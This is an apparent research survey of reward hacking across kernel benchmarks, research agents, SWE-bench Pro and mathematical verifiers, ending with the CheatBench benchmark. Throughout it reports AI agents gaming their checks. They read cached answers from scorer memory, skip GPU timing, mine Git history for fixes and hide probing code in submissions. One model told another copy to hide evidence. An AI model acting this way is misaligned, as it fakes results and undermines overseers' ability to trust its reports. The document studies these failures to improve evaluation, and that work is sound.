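The study's best example of a genuine gain shows how much the baseline matters even when a kernel is correct. GPT-5.5 wrote a version of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, that ran 8.5 times faster than the reference and used about half the memory. It passed on all four sets of inputs with errors below 0.00001. The reference computes GELU in seven operations, which the kernel fuses into one pass. TF32 makes no difference because GELU contains no matrix multiplication. But PyTorch also has GELU as a single built-in operation, and a user who already calls it would probably gain little or nothing from the new kernel.

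Compilers are a harder baseline to beat because they fuse such steps automatically. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes a system in which several language-model agents profile a kernel on the GPU, diagnose what limits its speed and try different repairs in parallel. On the 100 Level 1 tasks, its kernels averaged 1.56x over `torch.compile` in its default mode and were faster on 65. A few weak tasks, such as the diagonal matrix, can't account for 65 wins, though they may have raised the average. The developers also tried 12 of the kernels on 144 input shapes in total and saw similar speedups, which is good evidence that the kernels aren't narrowly specialized.

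The kernels reached 89% of the hardware's peak memory or arithmetic throughput on an H100, whichever was higher. An empty kernel that returns leftover memory would use almost none of either, so empty kernels are an unlikely explanation. However, the 89% figure doesn't show that all the memory traffic was necessary.

The system's worked example, multiplying a very large matrix by a vector, shows a much smaller speedup than the average. `torch.compile` took 2.09 ms. KernelAgent's first correct kernel took 9.52 ms, and eight rounds of work with Claude Opus 4.5 cut this to 1.95 ms, a 1.07x speedup over the compiler. A language model prompted for the same number of rounds without hardware measurements only reached 3.2 ms. Reading the matrix takes at least 1.28 ms at the H100's top memory speed, so the result is physically plausible, and no correct kernel could have achieved a speedup much above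 1.6x.

Attention, the central operation of the Transformer, is harder to improve because experts have spent years on it. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) compares agent-written attention kernels with three expert libraries: FlashAttention-4, NVIDIA's cuDNN and FlashInfer. These are some of its results:

| Workload | Speedup over FlashAttention-4 | Speedup over the fastest library |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sequence lengths, 64 numbers per head | 1.77x | 1.50x |
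| Mixed sequence lengths, 128 numbers per head | 1.59x | 1.33x |
| More realistic mix of lengths | 1.02x | 1.02x |
| Llama 8B generating text, 16 sequences of 512 tokens | 1.56x | 0.86x |
| Llama 8B generating text, 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens | 1.04x | 0.71x |

The first two rows are real gains over the best available software, but only for batches with mixed lengths. The fourth is an impressive gain over FlashAttention-4, but cuDNN was 1.81 times faster than FlashAttention-4 on that workload, so a user would do better to switch to cuDNN. Some of the improvement came from outside the kernels. In another case, the agent found that each call spent about 38 microseconds on a copy to the main processor, and removing that copy made the program about as fast as the existing library.

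If a benchmark names its exact baseline, others can at least check for this problem. *AVO* (2026) uses a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to evolve attention kernels. It specifies the cuDNN version and the exact FlashAttention-4 revision it compares them against. It uses the same configurations for the search and the final benchmark, so its results apply most directly to those configurations.

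Even a strong baseline goes out of date, because a new release of PyTorch can turn last year's 2x speedup into 1x without any change to the kernel. Lin and colleagues therefore score kernels by how far they close the gap between a fixed baseline and the hardware limit, which is the shortest time in which the GPU could do the necessary arithmetic and memory transfers. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. Their optimizing agent had a median score of 0.732 on 235 tasks taken from current AI models.

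## Why repeated search selects errors in the harness

Exploits are rare among the kernels that language models write, yet they keep turning up among the fastest ones. Nobody has to intend this. It follows from five premises:

1. The harness has a flaw that some program could trigger.
2. The system generates many different candidates.
3. A few of the candidates trigger the flaw.
4. Triggering the flaw raises the score more than honest work does.
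5. The system keeps the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose each candidate has a probability *q* of hitting a flaw worth 100x, while honest kernels never get much beyond 2x. Any exploit then outscores every honest kernel, so the best of *n* candidates is false whenever at least one of them is an exploit:

$$P(\text{false best}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 0.5%, an engineer who tests a single kernel has a 0.5% chance of reporting a false result. With 300 attempts, the number METR's agent made on a typical problem, the chance is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. The harness and the quality of the average candidate are the same in both cases.

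### How well the premises hold

A flawed measure doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing imperfect rewards caused reward hacking in five of nine settings. But kernel harnesses have a poor record. METR and @main_horse both found kernels that reused the reference's answer, which was still in memory. Baronio and colleagues found the same fault while preparing KernelBench for training, and fixed it by running the candidate before the reference.

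Baronio and colleagues also note that a kernel could pass after correctly computing only part of its output, because the rest of the memory still held the right answer. This makes the fault easier to reach than the example suggests, since a search could arrive at an almost empty kernel through a series of small improvements instead of having to find it in one step. A kernel that runs at PyTorch's speed but computes half of the output would score about 2x, and one that computes a tenth would score about 10x.

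The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is unrealistic because some tasks are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose only 5% of tasks have a reachable flaw, but one attempt in ten hits it on those tasks. The average rate is still 0.5%. With 300 attempts on each of KernelBench's 250 tasks, independent hits would produce about 194 false records, while these clustered hits would produce only 12 or 13, which is still enough to fill the top of a ranking.

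Over a whole project, an exploit is likely to appear even if the rate is much lower. If each kernel independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a flaw, an archive the size of Sakana's would have a 95% chance of containing at least one exploit.

Whether an exploit outscores legitimate work depends on the flaw. A kernel that skips its work takes only the time needed to start and finish, so it can beat the hardware limit that bounds every correct kernel. A kernel that copies PyTorch's own operator scores about 1x, so a search for speed drops it as soon as a legitimate kernel scores higher. An exploit that scores 1.3x would also lose to a legitimate 2x. Searching for speed therefore favours the flaws that give the largest speedups, though these are also the easiest to notice. Smaller exploits survive on tasks where legitimate gains are small, and their scores look plausible there.

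### The winner's curse and Goodhart's law

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of selection as a winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the item's value. Similarly, a system that samples many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to keep an answer whose score is too high. Scoring that answer again helps if the error was random noise, but not if it came from an exploit.

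The kernel example can show what more attempts do to the true result. Assume that honest speedups are spread evenly between 0 and 2x, and that an exploit is worth nothing to a user. Averaged over many searches, the outcome would be:

| Attempts | Chance that the best is false | Average reported speedup | Average true speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.5x | 1.0x |
| 5 | 2.5% | 4.1x | 1.6x |
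| 14 | 6.8% | 8.5x | 1.7x |
| 40 | 18% | 20x | 1.6x |
| 300 | 78% | 78x | 0.4x |

More attempts help at first because they produce better legitimate kernels. The true speedup peaks at 14 attempts and then falls, while the reported speedup keeps rising.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that as this kind of selection gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows the true reward to rise steadily. Whether it eventually falls depends on how bad the highest-scoring outputs are. They propose stopping near the turning point, which they estimate using outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. This is less useful for kernels, since anyone who can measure the true speedup can reject the exploits and keep searching.

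The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes four versions of the law from a paper by Manheim and Garrabrant. Kernel exploits mostly fit the extremal version, in which the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at extreme values. A higher score usually means a faster program among ordinary kernels, but a score of 100x usually means that the task or the harness has a fault. The adversarial version, in which someone games the measure, fits better when a model deliberately tailors its code to the test.

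A score can look reliable on ordinary output and still fail when used to select outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a small example with three possible answers. The model gives the worst answer only 2% of the time, and reward correlates positively with quality across its normal output. But the worst answer has the highest reward, so optimizing for reward makes that answer more common.

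The same problem affects anyone who validates a harness on a sample. Ouyang and colleagues checked KernelBench's random testing on 100 generated kernels. If one kernel in 200 were an exploit, a sample of 100 would contain none about 61% of the time. Even then, a search with 300 attempts would probably produce at least one.

### What an average hides

Suppose a system reports results on 100 tasks. On 95 of them its kernels really are 1.2x faster than PyTorch, and on the other five it reports false speedups of 100x.

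| Statistic | As reported | Without the five false results |
|---|---|---|
| Largest speedup | 100x | 1.2x |
| Arithmetic mean | 6.14x | 1.2x |
| Geometric mean | 1.50x | 1.2x |
| Median | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| Tasks faster than PyTorch | 100 | 95 |

The arithmetic mean adds the speedups and divides by 100, so the five false results contribute 5 of the 6.14. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the hundredth root, which reduces the effect of extreme values but doesn't remove it. The median correctly describes the typical task but doesn't show that five results are false.

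A large gap between the mean and the median is a good reason to check individual results. CUDA-L1's corrected results have such a gap, with a mean of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x. However, a few large, genuine gains can also produce a gap. If the five false speedups were 2x instead of 100x, the arithmetic mean would be 1.24x and the geometric mean 1.23x, so no summary statistic would look suspicious.

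Selection can also happen before anyone averages the results. Kevin, the model that Baronio and colleagues trained, reached an 82% correctness rate and a 1.10x mean speedup when they kept the best result from 16 separate attempts per task, each with eight rounds of revision (up to 128 kernels per task). The average attempt produced a correct kernel on 46% of tasks and had a mean speedup of 0.40x, with failures counted as zero. Reporting both sets of numbers, as Baronio and colleagues do, is good practice because an exploit in one of the 16 attempts would determine the best result but would have only a sixteenth of the weight in the average.

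### False records as examples

In an evolutionary search, early results influence later attempts. The AI CUDA Engineer included in a prompt up to five kernels that had passed the comparison, with the fastest last. In their September paper, Lange and colleagues tested three ways of choosing these examples: the single fastest kernel, the five fastest in order of speed, or ten random earlier kernels. The five fastest tended to give the most consistent improvement.

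That choice also gives an exploit the best chance of spreading. If the model writes four more like it, every kernel in the prompt will be an exploit.

Suppose an exploit appears after 12 of the 40 kernels in a search like the one from February. The remaining 28 would contain an average of 0.14 more exploits at the original rate of 0.5%, but seven if the model copies the exploit in a quarter of its attempts.

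Ranking by speed also penalizes bug fixes. If a later round had fixed the bug in Sakana's 150x kernel, the kernel's score would have fallen to its real speed of about 0.3x, and the system would have ranked the working version far below the broken one.

In its last stage, Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer searched an archive for fast kernels for similar operations, so a kernel that exploited the evaluation code could also reach other tasks. The design alone doesn't show that exploits spread this way, since models would have to copy them.

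### Do models copy an accepted shortcut?

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a Harvard Business School preprint, Vaid (2026) tested this with coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents that cheated usually made their code return the wrong answer for that one test.

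Agents in teams could open a file containing their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The difference between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The two figures seem to come from live teams, where Vaid did not randomly choose which agents saw one. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would raise both the number of cheats in the file and the number of agents who cheated afterwards. Other experiments used planted cheats, so they are better evidence of cause. In one of them, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the study, and from 9% to 86% for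 GPT-4.1.

Agents copied the cheat partly because it was labeled as accepted. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But the agents had also learned a method that worked, and 74 of 84 still copied it with the labels removed, compared with 81 of 84 who saw the full record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats still cheated.

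In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a filter for duplicate programs wouldn't have stopped the cheating from spreading. Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

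An evolutionary search resembles Vaid's "accepted" condition, since it normally shows a model only programs that passed. But copying is probably less common in kernel work, because an honest kernel can pass its test, while honest code in Vaid's experiments never could. Cheating rates also varied with the problem and the model. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

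Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived a condition for when a hack spreads. They consider a chain of coding agents in which each one sees *k* passing programs from the previous one, chosen at random. While hacks are rare, their share *x* of the passing programs changes at each step roughly as follows:

$$x_{t+1} \approx R\,x_t, \qquad R = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

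Here θ₁ is the probability that an agent uses the hack after seeing one hacked program among its *k* examples, and *u*₀ is the rate at which it passes the test without any hacked examples. An agent sees a hack with a probability of about *kx* and then uses it with probability θ₁, so each attempt adds about *kxθ*₁ hacks. Each attempt also adds about *u*₀ honest passing programs, which lower the share of hacks. With five examples and a θ₁ of 0.1, that share doubles at each step if agents succeed honestly 25% of the time, but shrinks by more than a third if they succeed honestly 80% of the time.

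The experiments broadly fit this. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On tasks that a model solved at most half the time, hacks persisted in several chains after the agent that introduced them had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind of hack became more common.

Dilution depends on choosing the examples at random. If a search picks the fastest kernels instead, a single false record appears in almost every later prompt, however many legitimate kernels the archive contains. The share of exploits in the next round is then close to θ₁, even if *x* was tiny.

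### How reinforcement learning magnifies a lone exploit

In reinforcement learning, an exploit can change the model itself. For each task, Baronio and colleagues' basic training method samples 16 kernels and converts each reward *r* into an advantage, which determines how strongly the update reinforces that kernel:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 15 kernels fail and one passes by copying PyTorch. The copy's reward is 1.3, but the size of the reward cancels out of the advantage formula, so we can set it to 1. The mean is then 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242. The copy's advantage is (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about 3.9, the highest value possible in a group of 16.

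Honest successes can weaken this effect, but only if the exploit doesn't also inflate the speed:

| Group of 16 kernels | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of each honest kernel | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy of PyTorch, 15 failures | 3.9 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 copy of PyTorch, 8 honest kernels at 1x, 7 failures | 0.88 | 0.88 | −1.13 |
| 1 false speedup of 100x, 8 honest kernels at 1x, 7 failures | 3.9 | −0.23 | −0.29 |

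In the last group, the false speedup raises the mean so far that correct kernels fall below it. Training then discourages them almost as much as it discourages failures. CUDA-L1's cap of 1.5 standard deviations would cut the exploit's advantage by more than half, but it wouldn't make the correct kernels' advantage positive.

Kevin's final training run used a more elaborate version. For each task, the model had 16 conversations of four rounds each, and the method compared all 64 kernels. The reward for each round also included the scores of later rounds, multiplied by 0.4 for each round of delay, to encourage slow kernels that lead to fast ones. If the only success among the 64 is an exploit in the last round of one conversation, that round's advantage is about 7.3. The three failed rounds before it get advantages of about 0.3, 1.0 and 2.8, so the update also reinforces the attempts that led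 to the exploit.

Baronio and colleagues observed this problem in early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Besides copying the reference, the model wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch if the kernel failed. It also submitted an empty program that inherited its behaviour from the reference. According to Baronio and colleagues, hacked kernels were probably the only ones with a positive reward, so the normalization reinforced them disproportionately. The first row of the table describes this situation.

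### Do stronger models exploit less?

If models exploit a harness because the task is too hard for them, better models should exploit it less. Baronio and colleagues switched to the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B for this reason. The calculation partly supports their choice, since eight honest successes reduce the advantage of a copied answer from 3.9 to 0.88.

The larger model still found shortcuts. On tasks that called for fusing several operations, it fused the simple ones, such as ReLU, and left the computationally intensive convolution to PyTorch. This is mild reward hacking, because the program is correct and a user would keep whatever speed it gained. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. Because they had changed both the model and the rules, Kevin's results don't show how much the larger model helped by itself.

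Evidence from 2026 is less favourable to the objection. GPT-5.5 wrote the false 374x ReLU kernel although ReLU is one of the easiest operations to program. Hu and colleagues gave models ten programs from an agent that had learned to add a configuration file which makes failed tests count as passed. They then measured how often each model did the same on a new task. In a separate test, models whose first attempt had failed could revise their code after seeing the error messages:

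| Model | Hacks on the first attempt | Hacks while revising a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0% | 1% |

The weakest model in the table hardly ever used the hack. Hu and colleagues note that a model needs both the ability to carry out a hack and the tendency to use it, so greater skill can raise the rate. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are both strong models, but their rates on the first attempt were 85% and 0.4%. Training in how to behave probably explains much of the difference. GPT-5.5's rate rose after it had failed and received feedback, as normally happens in a long search.

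Greater skill at writing kernels also helps less as legitimate kernels approach the hardware's limits. Each additional gain becomes smaller and harder to find, while a flaw that lets a kernel skip its work still increases measured speed as much as before.

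## Research and coding agents that gain score without doing the task

Automatic scoring also fails outside GPU code. In 2024, Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system built to do machine-learning research on its own, hit the time limit for its experiments and tried to extend it instead of making its code faster.

The AI Scientist was an early agent, meaning a language model that works in many steps, running commands and reading the results to decide what to do next. Unlike a model that writes a kernel and has no part in the test after submitting it, an agent often works on a machine that also holds the scoring code or the answers, and it may have internet access. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, list cheating with such tools among the new difficulties of evaluating agents.

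### Tampering with the scorer on RE-Bench

RE-Bench is METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, such as speeding up a training script or writing a fast kernel. The agent has several hours to get the best score it can and can usually read the scoring code. In June 2025, METR reported that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, had raised their scores by interfering with the evaluation.

In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast kernel. Its program searched the scorer's variables for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The program also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU. KernelBench kernels had shown both faults separately. An ordinary bug could explain many of those cases, but it can hardly explain a search through the scorer's variables.

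In another task, the agent must make a training script run faster without changing the resulting model. The shortcut was to copy a finished reference model instead of training one.

METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on RE-Bench but in less than 1% of its runs on HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks. METR suggested this might be because RE-Bench shows the model the whole scoring function, which is plausible because a model can more easily exploit a flaw in code it can read. Another possible explanation is that a higher score is always better on RE-Bench, so an agent that runs out of legitimate ways to improve still has a reason to continue, whereas most HCAST tasks end in success or failure. Running the same tasks with the scoring code visible in only half the runs would distinguish between these explanations.

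The rates may also be too low. METR detected and catalogued the cases with simple methods for monitoring the models' written reasoning (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025), and these methods can miss a shortcut that the reasoning never mentions.

### Poolside's weekend record

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, encountered the problem during its own training. SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, takes its tasks from real software projects. The agent receives a project as it stood before a known fix, with a description of the issue, and has to write a fix that passes the tests.

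*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside's staff found one Monday that the score of Laguna M.1, a model being trained with reinforcement learning, had "leapt 20%" over the weekend to about 64%. That score would have put the model at the top of the public leaderboard, above much larger models. The starting score was about 44% if the 20% means percentage points, or about 53% if it means a relative increase.

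The staff became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way. If it had really become so much better at fixing software, those scores should have improved too.

Programmers use a system called Git to record every change to a project. The benchmark had restored the files to their state before the fix but left the later changes in the Git record. The agent searched the record for the problem it was supposed to solve, found the change that solved it, and read the code. Somebody had publicly reported this leak in SWE-bench Pro the year before, and Poolside also found it in other benchmarks, including Multi-SWE-bench.

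Poolside removed the later history, then reviewed more of the agent's work and found that the agent was still looking for a reference solution instead of solving the task itself. It tried to download the original projects from GitHub, which hosts most of them. With GitHub blocked, it tried web archives, another hosting site and package registries, which distribute finished versions of programs. The agent kept looking even though some of these attempts failed.

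Cutting off internet access would stop agents from finding solutions online, but many tasks need downloads, and looking things up is part of a programmer's job. Adams and colleagues found one case hard to classify. On an image-rendering task, the agent found a small program for a similar problem on its author's website and took inspiration from it without copying it directly, which a human engineer would probably also do.

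They do not report a score for the same model after the repair, so the false part of the jump is unknown. An audit by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, gives some idea of how large such effects can be. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, at its "Max" setting, retrieved the fix rather than deriving it. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the Git history and restricted internet access. The model could probably have solved some of those tasks honestly, so the 63% probably overstates the false share of its score.

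How often agents cheat depends heavily on the benchmark and the models. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, which found that agents had searched for published solutions or overwritten the tests in only 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%).

### Leaked answers and broken checkers

In Poolside's case, the agent submitted a correct fix based on what the project's own programmers had written, and the tests rightly accepted it. Better tests wouldn't have lowered the score, just as they can't when a model has seen the solution in training. To find out what the model could do by itself, Poolside would have to run it again without access to the programmers' fix.

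A broken checker accepts wrong work or rejects correct work. The false ReLU kernel is an example of the first error, and SWE-bench Pro has both. OpenAI audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. Others require details that the task description never mentions, so correct fixes fail.

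| Fault | Is the submitted code right? | Effect on the score | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | Usually | Too high | Remove the answer and rerun the agent |
| Tests check too little | Not always | Too high | Add tests and rescore the same code |
| Tests demand unstated details | Often | Too low | Relax the tests or state the details |

Leaked fixes and overly strict tests can reinforce each other. If a test checks for a detail the task never states, most honest solutions fail, but the original fix passes, as the benchmark's designers confirmed. An agent that copies the fix therefore gains the most on tasks where the tests unfairly reject honest solutions. Blocking access to the fix without also correcting the tests could make a model look worse than it is.

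A weak checker can also inflate a score even when the agent doesn't exploit it. METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The test score measures only the part of the job that the tests cover.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a repair that blocks GitHub, gives the agent a fresh Git history with a single commit, and restores the real history only for scoring. The Center warns that its repairs may be incomplete and that the widely distributed copies of the benchmark may still have the leak. Two published SWE-bench Pro scores may therefore come from quite different tests.

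### Loose verifiers in mathematics

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, to 67 mathematical problems. Most involve finding an object with some extreme property, such as the tightest packing of a set of shapes. A program called a verifier scores each proposed object. The paper reports good results on many of the problems, but also a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding real solutions.

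Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, described a case on his blog. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. To allow for rounding, the first verifier treated two distances as equal if they agreed to a high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many corners in almost the same spot.

A small example shows how an invalid polygon can pass. Suppose the verifier ignores differences below 0.000001. A long, thin polygon has eight corners, four at each end, with the ends one unit apart. The four corners at each end are within 0.0000001 of each other, so the distances from any corner to the four at the opposite end differ by at most 0.0000001. The verifier counts these distances as equal, so all eight corners pass. In exact arithmetic the distances can differ, and the polygon doesn't answer the question.

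The tolerance fails when the search finds shapes with details smaller than the tolerance, much as KernelBench's tolerance failed for softmax. The flaw doesn't show on an ordinary polygon because its corners are far apart. Exact arithmetic closes the loophole because it needs no tolerance.

Georgiev and colleagues mention another weakness, which is that a verifier can check only a limited number of points even when a condition has to hold everywhere. One of their problems asks for polynomials with coefficients of 1 or −1 whose minimum absolute value on the unit circle in the complex plane is as large as possible. The polynomial 1 + z equals 0 at z = −1, so its true minimum is 0, but a verifier that checked three evenly spaced points, starting at z = 1, would measure 2, 1 and 1 and report a minimum of 1. The researchers used many more points than this and checked the finished polynomials again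 on a finer grid.

Models don't always exploit a tolerance they can see. In one test, a language model had to stack blocks so that they overhung the edge of a table, and the scoring code had a small numerical tolerance. The model worked out where the limit was and placed the stack inside it by twice the tolerance, giving up a tiny amount of overhang. The exact solution is well known, and the model may simply have reproduced it.

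Mathematicians can often check the final object much more strictly than every candidate during the search. Georgiev and colleagues accepted arrangements of points on a sphere with an error below 0.00000001, but they describe these as candidates that still need a proof. For one construction, they obtained a formal proof that a computer could check. In such work, an exploit wastes search time but doesn't have to reach the published result. No comparable proof exists for a kernel's running time, which someone has to measure.

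### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software.

METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR scored such runs:

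| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. To see how the treatment of cheating can matter so much, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so tasks of this length would be beyond the horizon, exactly at it or well within it, respectively.

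Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, underestimates ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out would be fair only if cheating were unrelated to difficulty. If the model mostly cheats when it is stuck, this method removes tasks it would have failed. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

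METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The lowest figure seems the most useful to someone who wants to delegate work, because a run that ends in cheating has failed the user even if the model could have done the task honestly. That figure is a poor guide for anyone worried about the model's maximum capability.

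### Accident, habit or knowing circumvention

All these systems gained score without doing the task, but the explanation may differ. The behavior may be an accident preserved by selection, which requires only a faulty candidate and a scorer that rates it above the alternatives. It may be a habit that reinforcement learning strengthened because it earned reward, whether or not the model represents it as forbidden. Or it may be knowing circumvention, where the model has worked out that the user would object and goes ahead anyway.

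The explanations can overlap, since training may strengthen a habit of knowingly breaking rules, but they call for different remedies. A better scorer prevents accidental exploits, but a model with a habit of exploiting may repeat it on the next task, as Poolside's model did when it moved from the Git history to the web.

Researchers have three main kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
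|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning before the act | Whether the model considered the rule | The model may leave it out |
| Answers when questioned afterwards | Whether the model can recognise the act as wrong | It may not have considered this earlier, or may give a false answer |
| Effect of an explicit prohibition | Whether an unclear rule explains the behaviour | A model may also break a clear rule because it follows instructions badly |

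A model's written reasoning is most useful for detecting an exploit when the exploit is complicated. METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automatic monitor could almost always detect its use from the text. Opening a file that contains the answer takes hardly any reasoning, so the lack of any mention of it is weaker evidence that the model didn't do it.

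People still dispute whether the AI CUDA Engineer "cheated", but an accident preserved by selection is enough to explain its false kernel, and the polygon too. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues mostly used, AlphaEvolve's language model writes a search program rather than proposing the object directly, and that program may try millions of objects in a fixed time. An ordinary numerical routine can push the corners together because doing so raises the score, so the idea need not have come from the language model.

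Poolside's model looks more like it was acting out of habit. Its behaviour became much more common during a weekend of training and persisted after the original leak was gone. In its written record, the agent openly said that it would search the history for a reference implementation, and it expressed pleasure at finding one. Nothing in the original prompt forbade this, and human programmers routinely read a project's history. When Poolside added an instruction not to use online solutions or copy from the Git record, the behaviour became less common but didn't disappear, so an unclear rule explains at most part of it. Adams and colleagues add that the instruction's effect also depends on how well the model follows instructions, so the remaining cases don't prove defiance.

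Training can reward the appearance of honesty in the same way. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic undid part of a training run after its agents learned to earn an honesty reward by adding too many disclaimers. The agents had also begun to address reviewers who weren't mentioned in their instructions.

The evidence for knowing circumvention is much stronger for o3. METR concluded from its monitoring that the models knew they were going against the user's intentions when they cheated. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time. METR asked afterwards, so these answers alone would show only that o3 could recognise the problem. The program that searched the scorer's variables is further evidence, because such code is hard to write without knowing its purpose.

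A small one-week replication published by BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, tested how instructions affect cheating. o3 cheated in all ten runs of the RE-Bench training task, as judged by another language model. Telling it that it had to train a model and couldn't copy the reference made no difference. Adding a line that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number to three in ten. With ten runs per condition, the drop is unlikely to be chance. Misunderstanding seems a poor explanation, since the threat reduced cheating and the clearer rule did not. But the project covered a single task, and its author calls the effect brittle.

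GPT-5.6 Sol also seems to belong here, because hiding code in one submission to learn about the tests and using that information later takes several steps with a common purpose. METR noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, and in some incidents that OpenAI shared, it tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was still somewhat reassured that such behaviour was open enough to detect. It would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

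The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models a set of computer-security tests, and all of them took banned shortcuts. When asked afterwards, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A model's denial of wrongdoing doesn't show whether it is concealing what it did, judges the rule differently, or gives a poor account of its own actions.

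### CheatBench

People found the cases so far by noticing a strange result or reading the records. These cases don't show how often different models would cheat given the same opportunities. Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety built CheatBench, published in September 2026, to measure this.

One way to measure this kind of cheating is to set an impossible task. *Every Model Cheats* describes coding tests by Zhong and colleagues that honest code can't pass, like those in Vaid's experiments. Cheating is then easy to identify, but an agent may decide that the test is faulty and try to repair it. Phan and colleagues therefore wanted success to look possible. Each of their tasks sets an expectation of honest work, includes a clue that leads to a shortcut, and defines what counts as cheating.

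In one task, the agent competes in a tournament to work out where a photograph was taken, based on what it shows. The image file contains a note of where the correct coordinates are stored. Seeing the note doesn't count against the agent, but trying to open the coordinates file does, even if the attempt fails. In other tasks, the agent can access a colleague's protein designs or a rival's finished report. In the software tasks, it can find the original fix in the Git history, as in Poolside's case.

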